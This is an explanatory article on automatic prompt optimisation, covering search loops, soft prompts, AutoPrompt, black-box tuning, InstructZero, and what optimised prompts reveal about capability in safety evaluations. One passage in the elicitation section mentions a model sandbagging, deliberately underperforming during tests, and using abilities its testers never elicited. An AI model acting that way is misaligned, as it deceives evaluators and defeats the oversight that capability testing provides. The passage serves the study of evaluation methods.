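# Automatic prompt optimisation and how far it can elicit what a language model can do

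## What a prompt optimiser does and what elicitation means

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a program to find the wording that makes a language model perform best on a task. The program changes only the prompt, not the model, so people who can't train a model can still use this method.

A language model works on text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and passes these lists through a long series of calculations that end in a probability for each token that could come next. The weights are the numbers that govern those calculations. They are set by training, and a large model has billions of them. A prompt is whatever text comes before the model's answer: an instruction, perhaps some worked examples, and the item to work on. The answer depends on both the weights and the prompt, so the same model can do well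 or badly on a question depending on how it is worded. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* that even punctuation can shift a score. This sensitivity makes it worthwhile to search for better prompts, but it also makes it harder to tell how good the model is.

### The search

In symbols, the problem is to find

p* = argmax over prompts p of m(p), where m(p) = E[ s( f(p, x), y ) ].

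Here x is a task item and y is its right answer. The function f is the target model, whose output the search is meant to improve, and f(p, x) is its answer to x under prompt p. The scoring rule s compares that answer with y, and E averages the scores over all the items the task might contain. "Argmax" denotes the prompt with the highest average score. The weights of f stay fixed throughout.

Nobody has all the items needed to compute that average exactly, so a program instead uses the mean score on a finite set of items with known answers. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) defines the objective from the start as the best score on a validation set. *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) describes most optimisers that work through a provider's interface in the same terms.

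*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) started with prompts that engineers had drafted in one quick pass. One prompt contained only the question of whether a text was hate speech, to be answered yes or no. The target model answered yes for a comment that a defendant in New Zealand would get too short a sentence because Muslim lives did not count, while the human label was no. The prompt did not define hate speech, and the comment was angry and mentioned a religious group.

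A second language model, the optimiser model, now reads the instruction together with the error and proposes replacements, called candidates. The same model can be both target and optimiser. One candidate here asked whether the text targets a group for its religion, gender or other personal traits. The program tries each candidate on a batch of labelled comments. A rollout is one run of the target model on one item, with its score. Suppose the first draft labels 38 of 50 comments correctly and three candidates get 41, 36 and 44. The program keeps the one with 44, or perhaps the best two, and repeats the process.

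Most methods share this cycle of proposing, scoring and keeping. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a general framework whose parts each system implements differently. The rule for keeping candidates can simply be to discard a fixed share of them each round. *From Monolithic to Modular* uses a stricter rule, replacing the current prompt only if the best new candidate beats it on the validation set. This prevents the validation score from falling, but true accuracy can still fall because a candidate may win on those particular items by luck.

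For that reason, a careful search uses separate sets of data. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) split 100, 200 or 300 examples evenly into a training set and a validation set. The optimiser model used errors on the training set to revise the prompt, and validation scores determined which revision was kept. After at most three rounds, the selected prompt was evaluated on a separate test set that had not been used in the search.

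Each division of the data guards against a different problem. The optimiser model is given the training errors and may copy their answers into the prompt. It is not given the validation items, but the search picks the candidate that scores highest on them, and the highest of many noisy scores is too high on average. If twenty candidates are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and are scored on 50 items, the best score will typically be about 90%. Only a held-out test set, which plays no part in any choice, removes this selection bias from the reported figure.

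Researchers do not always keep test data separate from the data used for tuning. Pryzant and colleagues set aside 150 test items per task, but they reported the maximum test score over the last few surviving candidates, so they were using the test set, to a small extent, to choose a prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists reusing tuning data for final results among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. Its tuning set covers both training and validation in the sense used above. The guidance adds that the number of items usually matters more than the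 percentages.

### Why text is hard to optimise, and two kinds of gradient

Training a model is also a search for a better score, over billions of weights, and it works because weights are continuous. If L is the model's error and v₁ to vₙ are the numbers being adjusted, the gradient is the vector of derivatives (∂L/∂v₁, …, ∂L/∂vₙ). Each derivative is the rate at which the error would rise if that number increased slightly. The training program moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers the error, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

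Words can't be changed by tiny amounts. No word lies a thousandth of the way from "offensive" to "hateful", so there is no derivative to follow. Swapping one for the other may raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the program can find out which only by running the model again. It can't try every possible instruction either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an instruction of 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, since testing even a thousand candidates on 50 items each takes 50,000 rollouts.

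Some methods use the fact that embeddings, unlike words, are continuous. One approach adjusts the embedding vectors directly instead of choosing words, which produces a soft prompt and requires access to the model's internals. InstructZero also searches over vectors, but it uses a language model to turn each one into a readable instruction. ProTeGi, by Pryzant and colleagues, works with text and has the optimiser model write down what is wrong with the current prompt.

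Pryzant and colleagues called these written criticisms "gradients", and the word has had two meanings in the field ever since. The criticism of the hate-speech prompt was that it assumed hate speech is explicit and easy to identify. The optimiser model then edited the prompt to correct this, much as a training program adjusts a model's weights in the direction opposite to the derivative.

The criticism is usually called a "textual gradient", which distinguishes it from a numerical gradient, and the two are only loosely alike. A numerical gradient is calculated from the model's arithmetic, and a small enough step against it reduces the error. The criticism is a language model's guess at the cause of an error. The model may guess differently if asked again, and following either guess may lower the prompt's score, so the program has to score every edit. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor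 for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) states its objection to the comparison in its title.

### Learning inside the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and prompt optimisation uses it at two points.

The first is the target model, whose prompt may include solved items. Li and colleagues write the general form as [I, T, e₁, …, eₖ; x], where I is an instruction, T is text that guides the reasoning, each of the k examples e pairs an input with its answer, and x is the new item. The search can vary the instruction, the guiding text or the examples, including which examples to show and in what order. A gain may therefore come from better wording or from better examples, and a fair experiment separates the two. In their main experiments, Pryzant and colleagues picked two examples at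 random and kept them fixed, so the search could change only the rest of the prompt.

The optimiser model also learns in context, but from different material. Its prompt contains the current candidate prompt, the items that candidate got wrong and, in some methods, earlier candidates with their scores. It has to infer from these what a better prompt would look like. What it infers is lost once that text leaves its context, except for what it writes into a candidate.

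### Elicitation, capability and propensity

Evaluators came to prompt optimisation from a different worry, that a poor prompt will make a model look weaker than it is. This matters when governments and AI companies test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. Elicitation means bringing out, after training, what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists several techniques besides prompting: giving the model tools such as a command line, choosing the best of many attempts, and using scaffolds, which are programs that lead a model through a task in steps. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrow task, is also elicitation in the broad sense, but it changes the model's weights.

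A model's score can depend heavily on the tester's effort. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. A different team then built a new scaffold around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimated that some enhancements of this kind improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Both figures are now dated. They also reflect changes to much more than wording, so they don't show how much of the difference a prompt alone could make.

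The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a tester measured and the best performance that a stated kind of effort could reach. The gap for prompts under a page long differs from the gap for any prompt plus tools and fine-tuning. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation behind it is only a claim about one test configuration. No one can measure the full gap, because its upper end is unknown. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how much modest extra effort would add for agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so that evaluators could add a safety margin of about that size.

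A model can also score low for reasons other than lack of ability. Capability is what a model can do under some conditions, and propensity is what it tends to do under ordinary ones. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the distinction mathematically. They model the chance of success on an item as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's capability, b is the item's difficulty, a is the sharpness of the transition, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability therefore always raises the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only within a band where the tendency is neither too weak nor too strong.

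Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a one in two chance of $30, and a one in a hundred chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the chance of $500. Both choose wrongly, even if both can calculate the expected values.

Prompts readily change a model's propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes using system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to shift a model along such a scale. A better prompt may therefore raise a score because the model has stopped refusing or stopped submitting incomplete work. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) called failures like these "spurious" and told testers to fix them, whereas a mistake about a tricky technical concept counted as "real" unless an honest effort removed it. METR described this scheme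 as informed guesswork and had not confirmed that failures divide so neatly. A score under an optimised prompt is also poor evidence of propensity, because the optimiser searches for conditions that ordinary users may never produce.

### What a successful search proves and a failed one does not

The essayist Gwern (2020) found that most of GPT-3's apparent failures went away under another prompt or other settings, and wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A single prompt is enough to show that the model can reach a given score, but showing that no prompt reaches it would require ruling out every possible prompt, and a search tries perhaps a few hundred. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on capability but never an upper one, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation could still be improved. *Restricting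 the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that AI companies publish their capability results as lower bounds, along with the conditions of elicitation.

A high score is evidence that the model can do a task only if the prompt doesn't contain the answers and the score holds on items that neither the optimiser model nor the selection step has used. The model must also earn the score by doing the task, not by exploiting a loophole in the scoring or recalling a solution memorised in training. In-context learning makes success harder to interpret, because a long prompt may teach a skill as well as uncover one. Barnett and Thiergart give this as a reason to distrust reassuring results, since a model that lacks one component of a dangerous skill might acquire it from text in its context. Whether the prompt taught the skill or uncovered it hardly matters for misuse, because an attacker can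 supply the same text.

A failed search is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and how weak depends on the search. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, argues that automating the process should make a tester less likely to miss an ability. This seems right, since a thousand varied prompts that all fail are stronger evidence than three written by one person, but it would also help to know how often the same procedure finds abilities that a model certainly has. METR suggested a check of this sort with a password-locked model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. *The Elicitation Game* tests elicitation techniques on similar models and notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release.

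How much a missed ability matters depends on the risk. For misuse, testers only need to be better at elicitation than the attackers they have in mind, which is hard but gives them a definite standard to meet. Barnett and Thiergart see no such standard for a model that acts on its own with bad aims. The model might use abilities that no tester's prompt elicited, or it might sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms during the test.

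## Prompt tuning with gradients computed inside the model

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate how a small change in the prompt's embeddings would affect the model's error. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers used this calculation to build several prompt optimisers for models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5, none of which had more than about 11 billion weights. The scores from this work are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the mathematics is the same for any model that turns tokens into embeddings.

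### Training vectors in place of words

The simplest version is prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. It puts k vectors, together called the soft prompt, in front of the embeddings of the text. Each vector is the same length as a token's embedding, but training can give it any values, including ones that match no token's embedding.

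In each training step, the program puts the soft prompt P before the embeddings of a labelled item x and runs the model to find the probability it gives to the right answer y. The loss is

L = −log Pr(y | P, x),

which is zero when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as that probability falls. The program then works back through the layers with the chain rule of calculus, a procedure called backpropagation, until it has the derivative of L with respect to every number in P. It uses these derivatives to change only the soft prompt:

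P ← P − η ∂L/∂P,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Lester and colleagues took 30,000 such steps, with 32 items in each. The weights never move, but the calculation runs through all of them, so the program needs the whole model.

The largest model in the experiments, T5-XXL, has 11 billion weights, and its embeddings are 4,096 numbers long. A soft prompt of five vectors therefore has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trainable numbers, about one for every 540,000 weights. A prompt of the standard length, 100 vectors, has 409,600.

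Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with fine-tuning all the weights on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning did worse on the smaller T5 models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion weights. Larger models also needed fewer vectors. Most sizes did poorly with a single vector and gained little beyond 20, but T5-XXL, the largest, did well with one. The 2023 survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* adds that a soft prompt slows every later use of the model, which has to process the extra vectors each time.

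Lester and colleagues froze T5's weights only after training it for another 100,000 steps to continue ordinary text. The original T5 had learnt to fill gaps in text, and its training answers always began with a special marker. Without the extra training, several mid-sized models never produced a valid label on many of the tasks and scored 0% on them. METR would call this failure spurious because it comes from the form of the answer, but 30,000 steps of prompt tuning did not remove it. The paper's reported scores are also slightly too high, because they come from the same development sets that were used to decide when to stop training.

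Training so few numbers can help when the test items differ from the training items. A soft prompt trained on questions about Wikipedia articles scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, against 54.3 for the fully fine-tuned model. It did better on four of the six unfamiliar datasets and slightly worse on the other two. Lester and colleagues suggest that a soft prompt is less able to memorise quirks of its training data.

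*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) puts trainable vectors at every layer of the model instead of only at the input. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token, using the activations of earlier tokens. Prefix tuning adds a few imaginary tokens at the front and learns their activations, which influence all the tokens that follow. This gives the optimiser more control than an input vector, whose effect has to pass through all the layers. Adjusting the activations directly made training unstable, so Li and Liang generated them from a smaller matrix through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training.

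Prefix tuning roughly matched full fine-tuning of GPT-2 at turning tables of data into sentences, while training only about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights. It fell slightly short of fine-tuning at summarising news articles with a model called BART, scoring 35.05 against 37.25 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. Plain written instructions had failed on both models in preliminary trials, so the prefixes got far more out of the models than the instructions did. However, the prefixes were trained on tens of thousands of worked examples, and some of the skill may have come from those examples.

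### Estimating the effect of swapping a token

A gradient can also guide a search over real words. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, add a few "trigger" tokens to every item and improve them one position at a time. Suppose the current token in a position has embedding e(v), and the program is considering another with embedding e(w). If ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding in that position, the swap should change the loss by about

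ΔL ≈ (e(w) − e(v)) · ∇L.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. This first-order estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate. Since e(v) is the same for every possible replacement, the program only needs to compare e(w) · ∇L across the vocabulary. Ranking all 50,000 or so tokens then takes about as much computation as running the model once forwards and once backwards.

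A toy model with two-dimensional embeddings shows where the estimate goes wrong. Let the loss for an embedding (a, b) be (a − 2)² + (b − 1)², and let the current token be at (1, 0), where the loss is 2 and the gradient is (−2, −2).

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| plot | (4, 2) | −10 | +3 |
| story | (2, 0.5) | −3 | −1.75 |
| tone | (1, 1) | −2 | −1 |
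| the | (0, 0) | +2 | +3 |

For "story", the step from the current token is (1, 0.5), so the estimate is 1 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−2) = −3. "Plot" ranks first by this estimate, but it is so far from the current token that the loss starts rising again before reaching it. The predicted fall of 10 is also impossible, because the current loss is 2 and this loss is never negative.

AutoPrompt therefore uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. It takes the k tokens with the best estimates, runs the model with each of them in place, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. With k = 2 in the toy example, it would test "plot" and "story" and keep "story". Shin and colleagues used shortlists of 10 to 100 tokens and tested them on a different batch of items from the one used to compute the gradient.

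Their target models, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in a blank in a sentence. To classify a film review as positive or negative, the program puts the triggers and a blank after the review and checks which words the model predicts for the blank. RoBERTa reached 91.4% on the test set this way, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt and 96.7% after fine-tuning. For BERT, the search raised the score from 63.2% to 82.3%. Some of the gain may have come from the answer words, because the program also selected which words counted as positive or negative, while the handwritten prompt used only "fantastic" and "terrible".

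These prompts are unusually good evidence of what a model had already learnt. The best RoBERTa prompt had five trigger tokens, and the search allowed at most five answer words for each of the two classes. Fifteen tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry fewer than 240 bits of information, which is too little to store much from 67,000 training reviews, so RoBERTa's ability to judge a review must have come almost entirely from its original training. A soft prompt of 20,480 numbers can hold much more information, so a high score with one is weaker evidence.

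### Why tuned prompts are hard to read

The five triggers in RoBERTa's best prompt were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". AutoPrompt's objective doesn't reward grammar or sense, and few of the token sequences that lower the loss are readable English.

Researchers usually read a soft prompt by finding the word whose embedding is nearest to each vector. When Lester and colleagues did this, the words nearest to a single vector often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Prompts for a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which were on science and nature, had many nearby words like "science" and "engineering". But the nearest words made little sense when read in order.

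Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that even a readable result can be misleading. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks while pulling each one towards an unrelated text, using the objective

loss on the task + γ × distance from the unrelated text.

The distance is between the soft prompt and the embeddings of that text, and γ sets how strongly the prompt is pulled towards them. The 62 texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large corpus, some of it computer code. On average, the words nearest to the prompt matched the chosen text with an overlap score of at least 94%, which typically meant one wrong word, and accuracy was less than 2% lower than with an unrestricted soft prompt. With one prompt, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction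 to draw a conclusion from two facts.

Pulling the vectors towards a correct description of the task lowered accuracy by 1.6% on average, compared with 1.4% for the irrelevant texts. The loss was smaller in larger models. On film reviews, it fell from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest.

Khashabi and colleagues offer a partly geometric explanation. Each word is the nearest one to infinitely many points in the embedding space. Two soft prompts can therefore have the same nearest words but differ in small ways that a deep network amplifies into different behaviour. The experiment means that we can't establish what a soft prompt does from its nearest words alone. It doesn't prove that ordinary soft prompts are equally misleading, because the researchers built theirs to mislead.

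Rounding a finished soft prompt to the nearest words usually produces a bad text prompt, because rounding loses the small differences that made the soft prompt work. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) instead round at every training step. Their program keeps continuous vectors, finds the nearest real tokens, and computes the gradient with those tokens in the prompt. It then applies that gradient to the continuous vectors. A single step is often too small to change the nearest token, but the changes add up over many steps until a vector moves closer to a different token.

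On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, this produced text prompts with about 88% accuracy, compared with 93% for a soft prompt and 81% for the bare template. Restricting the prompt to real tokens therefore lost nearly half of the soft prompt's gain. The text prompts were not coherent English, even when the objective included a small reward for fluency. Their advantage was that they could be used on other models. With no further search, prompts found on GPT-2 Large raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model about nine times larger, from 59% to 72%.

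Soft prompts are much harder to move between models, since another model's embeddings may have a different length and arrangement. Wen and colleagues called this impossible, but *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) cites work in which soft prompts transferred between models and restored accuracy lost through compression. These claims may be compatible, because a compressed copy can keep the original's embedding space.

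### Tuning without the weights

Backpropagation requires the weights, but a search over soft prompts can do without it if the model's interface accepts embeddings and returns probabilities. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) built such a search in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*. Their soft prompt for RoBERTa had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 51,200 in all, which is too many to tune by trial and error. They searched over a list z of only 500 numbers and set

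P = Az + P₀,

where P₀ is a starting prompt made from random words and A is a fixed random matrix that stretches 500 numbers into 51,200. They had reason to think 500 would be enough, because earlier research had brought RoBERTa to 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance by adjusting a few hundred numbers in a similar way.

An evolutionary algorithm chose the values of z. It drew 20 lists of values at random from a bell-shaped distribution, measured the loss for each, shifted and reshaped the distribution towards the better ones, and drew again. The budget was 8,000 calls to the model, each covering the whole training set of 16 items per class, which comes to 256,000 rollouts for a task with two classes. The search did much worse when it used only the number of right answers instead of the probabilities, because that number hardly varies with so few items.

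Across seven tasks, black-box tuning averaged 73.0, against 63.5 for prompt tuning with gradients, 62.6 for handwritten prompts and 78.9 for full fine-tuning. Surprisingly, the search without gradients beat the one with them. Sun and colleagues suspect that the gradient method overfitted the tiny training sets. RoBERTa, with 355 million weights, is also far smaller than the T5 models on which prompt tuning worked well. The paper's headline result, an average above full fine-tuning, depends on starting three tasks from a soft prompt already trained on a large related dataset.

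*BBTv2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022), a second version of the method, does without that head start. It inserts vectors at all 24 layers, improves them one layer at a time, and reaches an average of 79.0. This is a tie with fine-tuning, since scores on individual tasks varied by several points between samples of training data. The second version needs deeper access to the model, because the interface must accept vectors at every layer, and neither version works through an interface that accepts only text.

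### Soft prompts on newer models

Soft prompts have not become the standard way to adapt open-weight models. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes prompt tuning as often unstable and typically weaker than LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small matrices added to the model's weights. The gap was already wide in the BBTv2 experiments, where LoRA averaged 78.0 on RoBERTa and prompt tuning averaged 63.5. The remedies in the survey include starting from soft prompts trained on related tasks and adjusting the soft prompt to each item.

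Results can also depend on details of the training program. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) used two programs to train soft prompts for two different experiments, and both experiments gave worse results when the programs were swapped. The paper's main proposal is a new way to read soft prompts. It fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, to take the whole soft prompt as input and write a text prompt as output, rather than looking up the nearest word for each vector. A fluent translation could still be wrong, so the text prompt has to be tested on the task itself.

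## Turning a continuous vector into a readable instruction with InstructZero

Black-box tuning needs no gradients, but it still has to feed vectors into the model it tunes. A closed model, which users can reach only through its provider's interface, usually accepts only text. *InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding an open-weight model, which reads a soft prompt and writes an instruction in ordinary words for the closed model to follow.

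InstructZero's main experiments used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) as the closed target model and Vicuna-13B, which has 13 billion weights, as the open-weight model. Both models are from 2023, so the scores are outdated, but later methods still use parts of the design.

### From ten numbers to a score

Each candidate begins as a vector z of only 10 numbers. The program multiplies it by a fixed matrix A, filled with random numbers between −1 and 1, to make the soft prompt:

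P = Az.

Each Vicuna embedding has 5,120 numbers and the soft prompt contains 3, 5 or 10 embeddings, so A maps 10 numbers to at least 15,360. Sun and colleagues had used the same method with 500 numbers instead of 10.

Ten numbers can be enough for two reasons. First, a random matrix of this shape roughly preserves relative distances. When a soft prompt has three embeddings, any two soft prompts are about 72 times as far apart as the short vectors they came from, so a search that relies on distances can work in the small space. Second, the soft prompt doesn't have to describe the task, because Vicuna also receives five solved examples. The soft prompt only has to influence which description of those examples Vicuna writes.

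Vicuna receives the soft prompt, the five examples and the words "The instruction was to", which it completes. The program puts the completed instruction in front of each of 20 validation items, without the examples, and sends them to ChatGPT. The score H(z) is the fraction of items ChatGPT answers correctly.

Vicuna is the optimiser model because it writes the candidate instructions, but it receives no scores or errors. Only the rule that chooses the next z learns from earlier results. That rule can't follow a gradient of H, because ChatGPT's internals can't be accessed and a small change in z often leaves the instruction unchanged.

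### Predicting the score of an untried vector

Chen and colleagues chose the vectors by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function when each measurement takes a lot of time or computation. The program fits a statistical model to the scores it has so far, which predicts the score of any untried vector and how uncertain that prediction is. It then runs its next rollouts where the predictions look most promising.

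The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores as random variables with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, k(z, z′), gives the covariance between the scores at vectors z and z′. In a typical kernel, the covariance is large when the vectors are close and falls towards zero as they move apart, so similar vectors tend to have similar scores.

Suppose the program has tried m vectors and recorded their scores in a list h. Its prediction for an untried vector z is a normal distribution with mean and variance

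μ(z) = **k**ᵀ(K + η²I)⁻¹h

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − **k**ᵀ(K + η²I)⁻¹**k**.

Here **k** is the list of kernel values between z and each tried vector, K is the m × m table of kernel values among the tried vectors, I is the identity matrix, and η² is the variance of the noise in a score. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the earlier scores, and the matrix inverse keeps two nearly identical vectors from counting twice. The predicted variance starts at k(z, z), the uncertainty before any measurement, and shrinks as the program tries vectors similar to z.

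The program then needs a rule for trading a high prediction against a large uncertainty. Chen and colleagues used expected improvement, the average amount by which z would beat the best score so far, b, counting any shortfall as zero:

u(z) = E[max(0, H(z) − b)].

For a normal distribution this works out as

u(z) = (μ − b)Φ(t) + σφ(t), with t = (μ − b)/σ,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t.

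Suppose the program has tried one vector, which scored 0.80, and must choose between two others. The formulas above assume an average score of zero, so we subtract a typical score of 0.60 from every score, which makes the observed score +0.20. Let k(z, z) be 0.04, for a standard deviation of 0.20, and ignore noise. Vector A is close to the tried vector, with a kernel value of 0.038, and vector B is further away, with a kernel value of 0.012. For A, the predicted mean is 0.60 + (0.038/0.04) × 0.20 = 0.79 and the variance is 0.04 − 0.038²/0.04 = 0.0039.

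| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Standard deviation | 0.062 | 0.191 |
| Chance of beating 0.80 | 44% | 23% |
| Expected improvement | 0.020 | 0.026 |

The program tries B because it could beat 0.80 by a lot. A is more likely to beat 0.80, but probably by very little.

InstructZero takes the 25 vectors with the highest expected improvement in each round. An evolutionary algorithm finds them by evaluating only the formulas, so this step uses no rollouts. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe the standard budget in *Use Your INSTINCT* as 40 random initial vectors plus 125 chosen by the search. At 20 items each, these 165 vectors take 3,300 rollouts. Chen and colleagues chose the length of the soft prompt by validation score, so a task could need more than one run.

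### Judging similarity by the answers

An ordinary kernel measures how similar two vectors are by the distance between them, but the score depends on how their instructions affect ChatGPT. Vicuna may turn distant vectors into nearly the same instruction or close ones into different instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore built an instruction-coupled kernel, which also uses ChatGPT's answers.

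Let l(z, z′) be an ordinary kernel based on distance, and let L be the table of its values among the m tried vectors. Let S be a second table, in which entry Sᵢⱼ measures how similar ChatGPT's answers were under instructions i and j, for instance the share of items on which they matched. The new kernel is

k(z, z′) = l(z)ᵀ L⁻¹ S L⁻¹ l(z′),

where l(z) is the list of ordinary kernel values between z and each tried vector.

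For a vector the program has already tried, say the i-th, l(z) is column i of L. Multiplying it by L⁻¹ gives a list with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and multiplying S by this list picks out a single row or column. The kernel between tried vectors i and j is therefore Sᵢⱼ. In matrix form, L L⁻¹ S L⁻¹ L = S. The distance between two vectors no longer affects their kernel value once ChatGPT has followed the instructions they produced.

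For an untried vector z, L⁻¹l(z) is a list of weights that expresses z as a mixture of the tried vectors. Suppose two tried vectors have an ordinary similarity of 0.5, but their instructions produced the same answers on 18 of 20 items, so their entry in S is 0.9. If a new vector has an ordinary similarity of 0.6 to each, its weights are 0.4 and 0.4, and its new similarity to each is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.76. Because the two tried instructions behave almost alike, a result from either one now has more influence on the prediction for a vector between them.

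With this formula, the weights shrink to zero far from all the tried vectors, and k(z, z) shrinks with them. The Gaussian process then assigns almost no uncertainty to unexplored regions, where an ordinary kernel would assign the most, so expected improvement favours vectors near those already tried.

The kernel still helped in practice. Chen and colleagues compared it with a purely distance-based kernel on ten tasks, and it produced the better instruction on nine. The average score was 0.66 with the new kernel and 0.50 with the distance-based one. The exception was unscrambling words, where the distance-based kernel scored 0.67 and the new one scored 0.58.

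### The result on 32 tasks

The main experiment covered 32 short language tasks, such as adding two numbers, translating a word, negating a sentence or picking the animals out of a list. Chen and colleagues compared InstructZero with two baselines. APE, an earlier method, has a language model write instructions from examples and keeps the ones that score best. In this experiment, APE's instructions were written by ChatGPT, a stronger model than Vicuna. The other baseline, uniform sampling, used the same two models and the same number of vectors as InstructZero but drew all the vectors at random.

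InstructZero had the best or joint-best test accuracy on all 32 tasks. On the animal-picking task, its instruction scored 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the one from uniform sampling and 0.04 for APE's, which was to sort the list alphabetically and take every other item. That rule presumably fit some of APE's examples by chance.

In another task, ChatGPT had to name the stronger of two animals, and the best instruction improved over three consecutive rounds. In the first round, it was to find "the most dangerous animal in the zoo", and ChatGPT got 0.65 of the validation items right with it. In the second, it was to find out which of two animals is stronger, which scored 0.80. In the third, it described a system that takes in two animals and outputs the stronger, and it scored 1.00. The second and third instructions mean much the same thing to a human reader. The third may have done better because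 it specifies the form of the input and output, though the difference was only four items.

Chen and colleagues also tested Vicuna without an optimised soft prompt. In one condition they replaced the soft prompt with a manually written text taken from APE, and in the other they gave Vicuna only the five examples.

| Task | Handwritten prompt | Examples alone | InstructZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters List | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
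| Sum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Negation | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Larger Animal | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Formality | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

ChatGPT could add two numbers in 2023, so a score of 0.00 on Sum means that Vicuna's instruction was bad or that ChatGPT's answers took the wrong form. InstructZero could also discard bad instructions after scoring them, so the large differences in the table reflect both a better soft prompt and the choice among many candidates.

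The Letters List task asks for a word with its letters spaced out. In the conference version of the paper, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) list the winning text as an instruction to input "matter" and get "m a t t e r" as output. This is a worked example, so ChatGPT's perfect score came from in-context learning, even though this condition was meant to have no examples.

### How well the claims hold up

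Uniform sampling is the most informative baseline, because it differs from InstructZero only in how the program picks vectors. On the animal-picking task, uniform sampling accounted for 0.68 of InstructZero's 0.88 lead over APE, and Bayesian optimisation added the other 0.20, so much of InstructZero's strength on that task came from having Vicuna write many varied instructions and testing them all.

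The comparison with APE is less fair. APE's original version ranks instructions by the log-probability the target model gives to the right answer, a much finer measure than counting right answers. ChatGPT's interface returned only text, so Chen and colleagues ran APE without log-probabilities, and they attribute its poor results to this. Anyone using ChatGPT would have faced the same restriction, but the experiment doesn't show how the two methods compare when log-probabilities are available.

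When Lin and colleagues reran both methods on 30 of the tasks, three times each, InstructZero's advantage over APE nearly disappeared. Its average rank among four methods was 2.57, and APE's was 2.60. APE was best or joint best on 11 tasks and InstructZero on 5. On Letters List, InstructZero averaged 0.59 instead of the original 1.00. Some of the discrepancy may come from the version of ChatGPT, which Lin and colleagues had to choose because Chen and colleagues had not specified theirs, but a lead on all 32 tasks should have held up better in a rerun.

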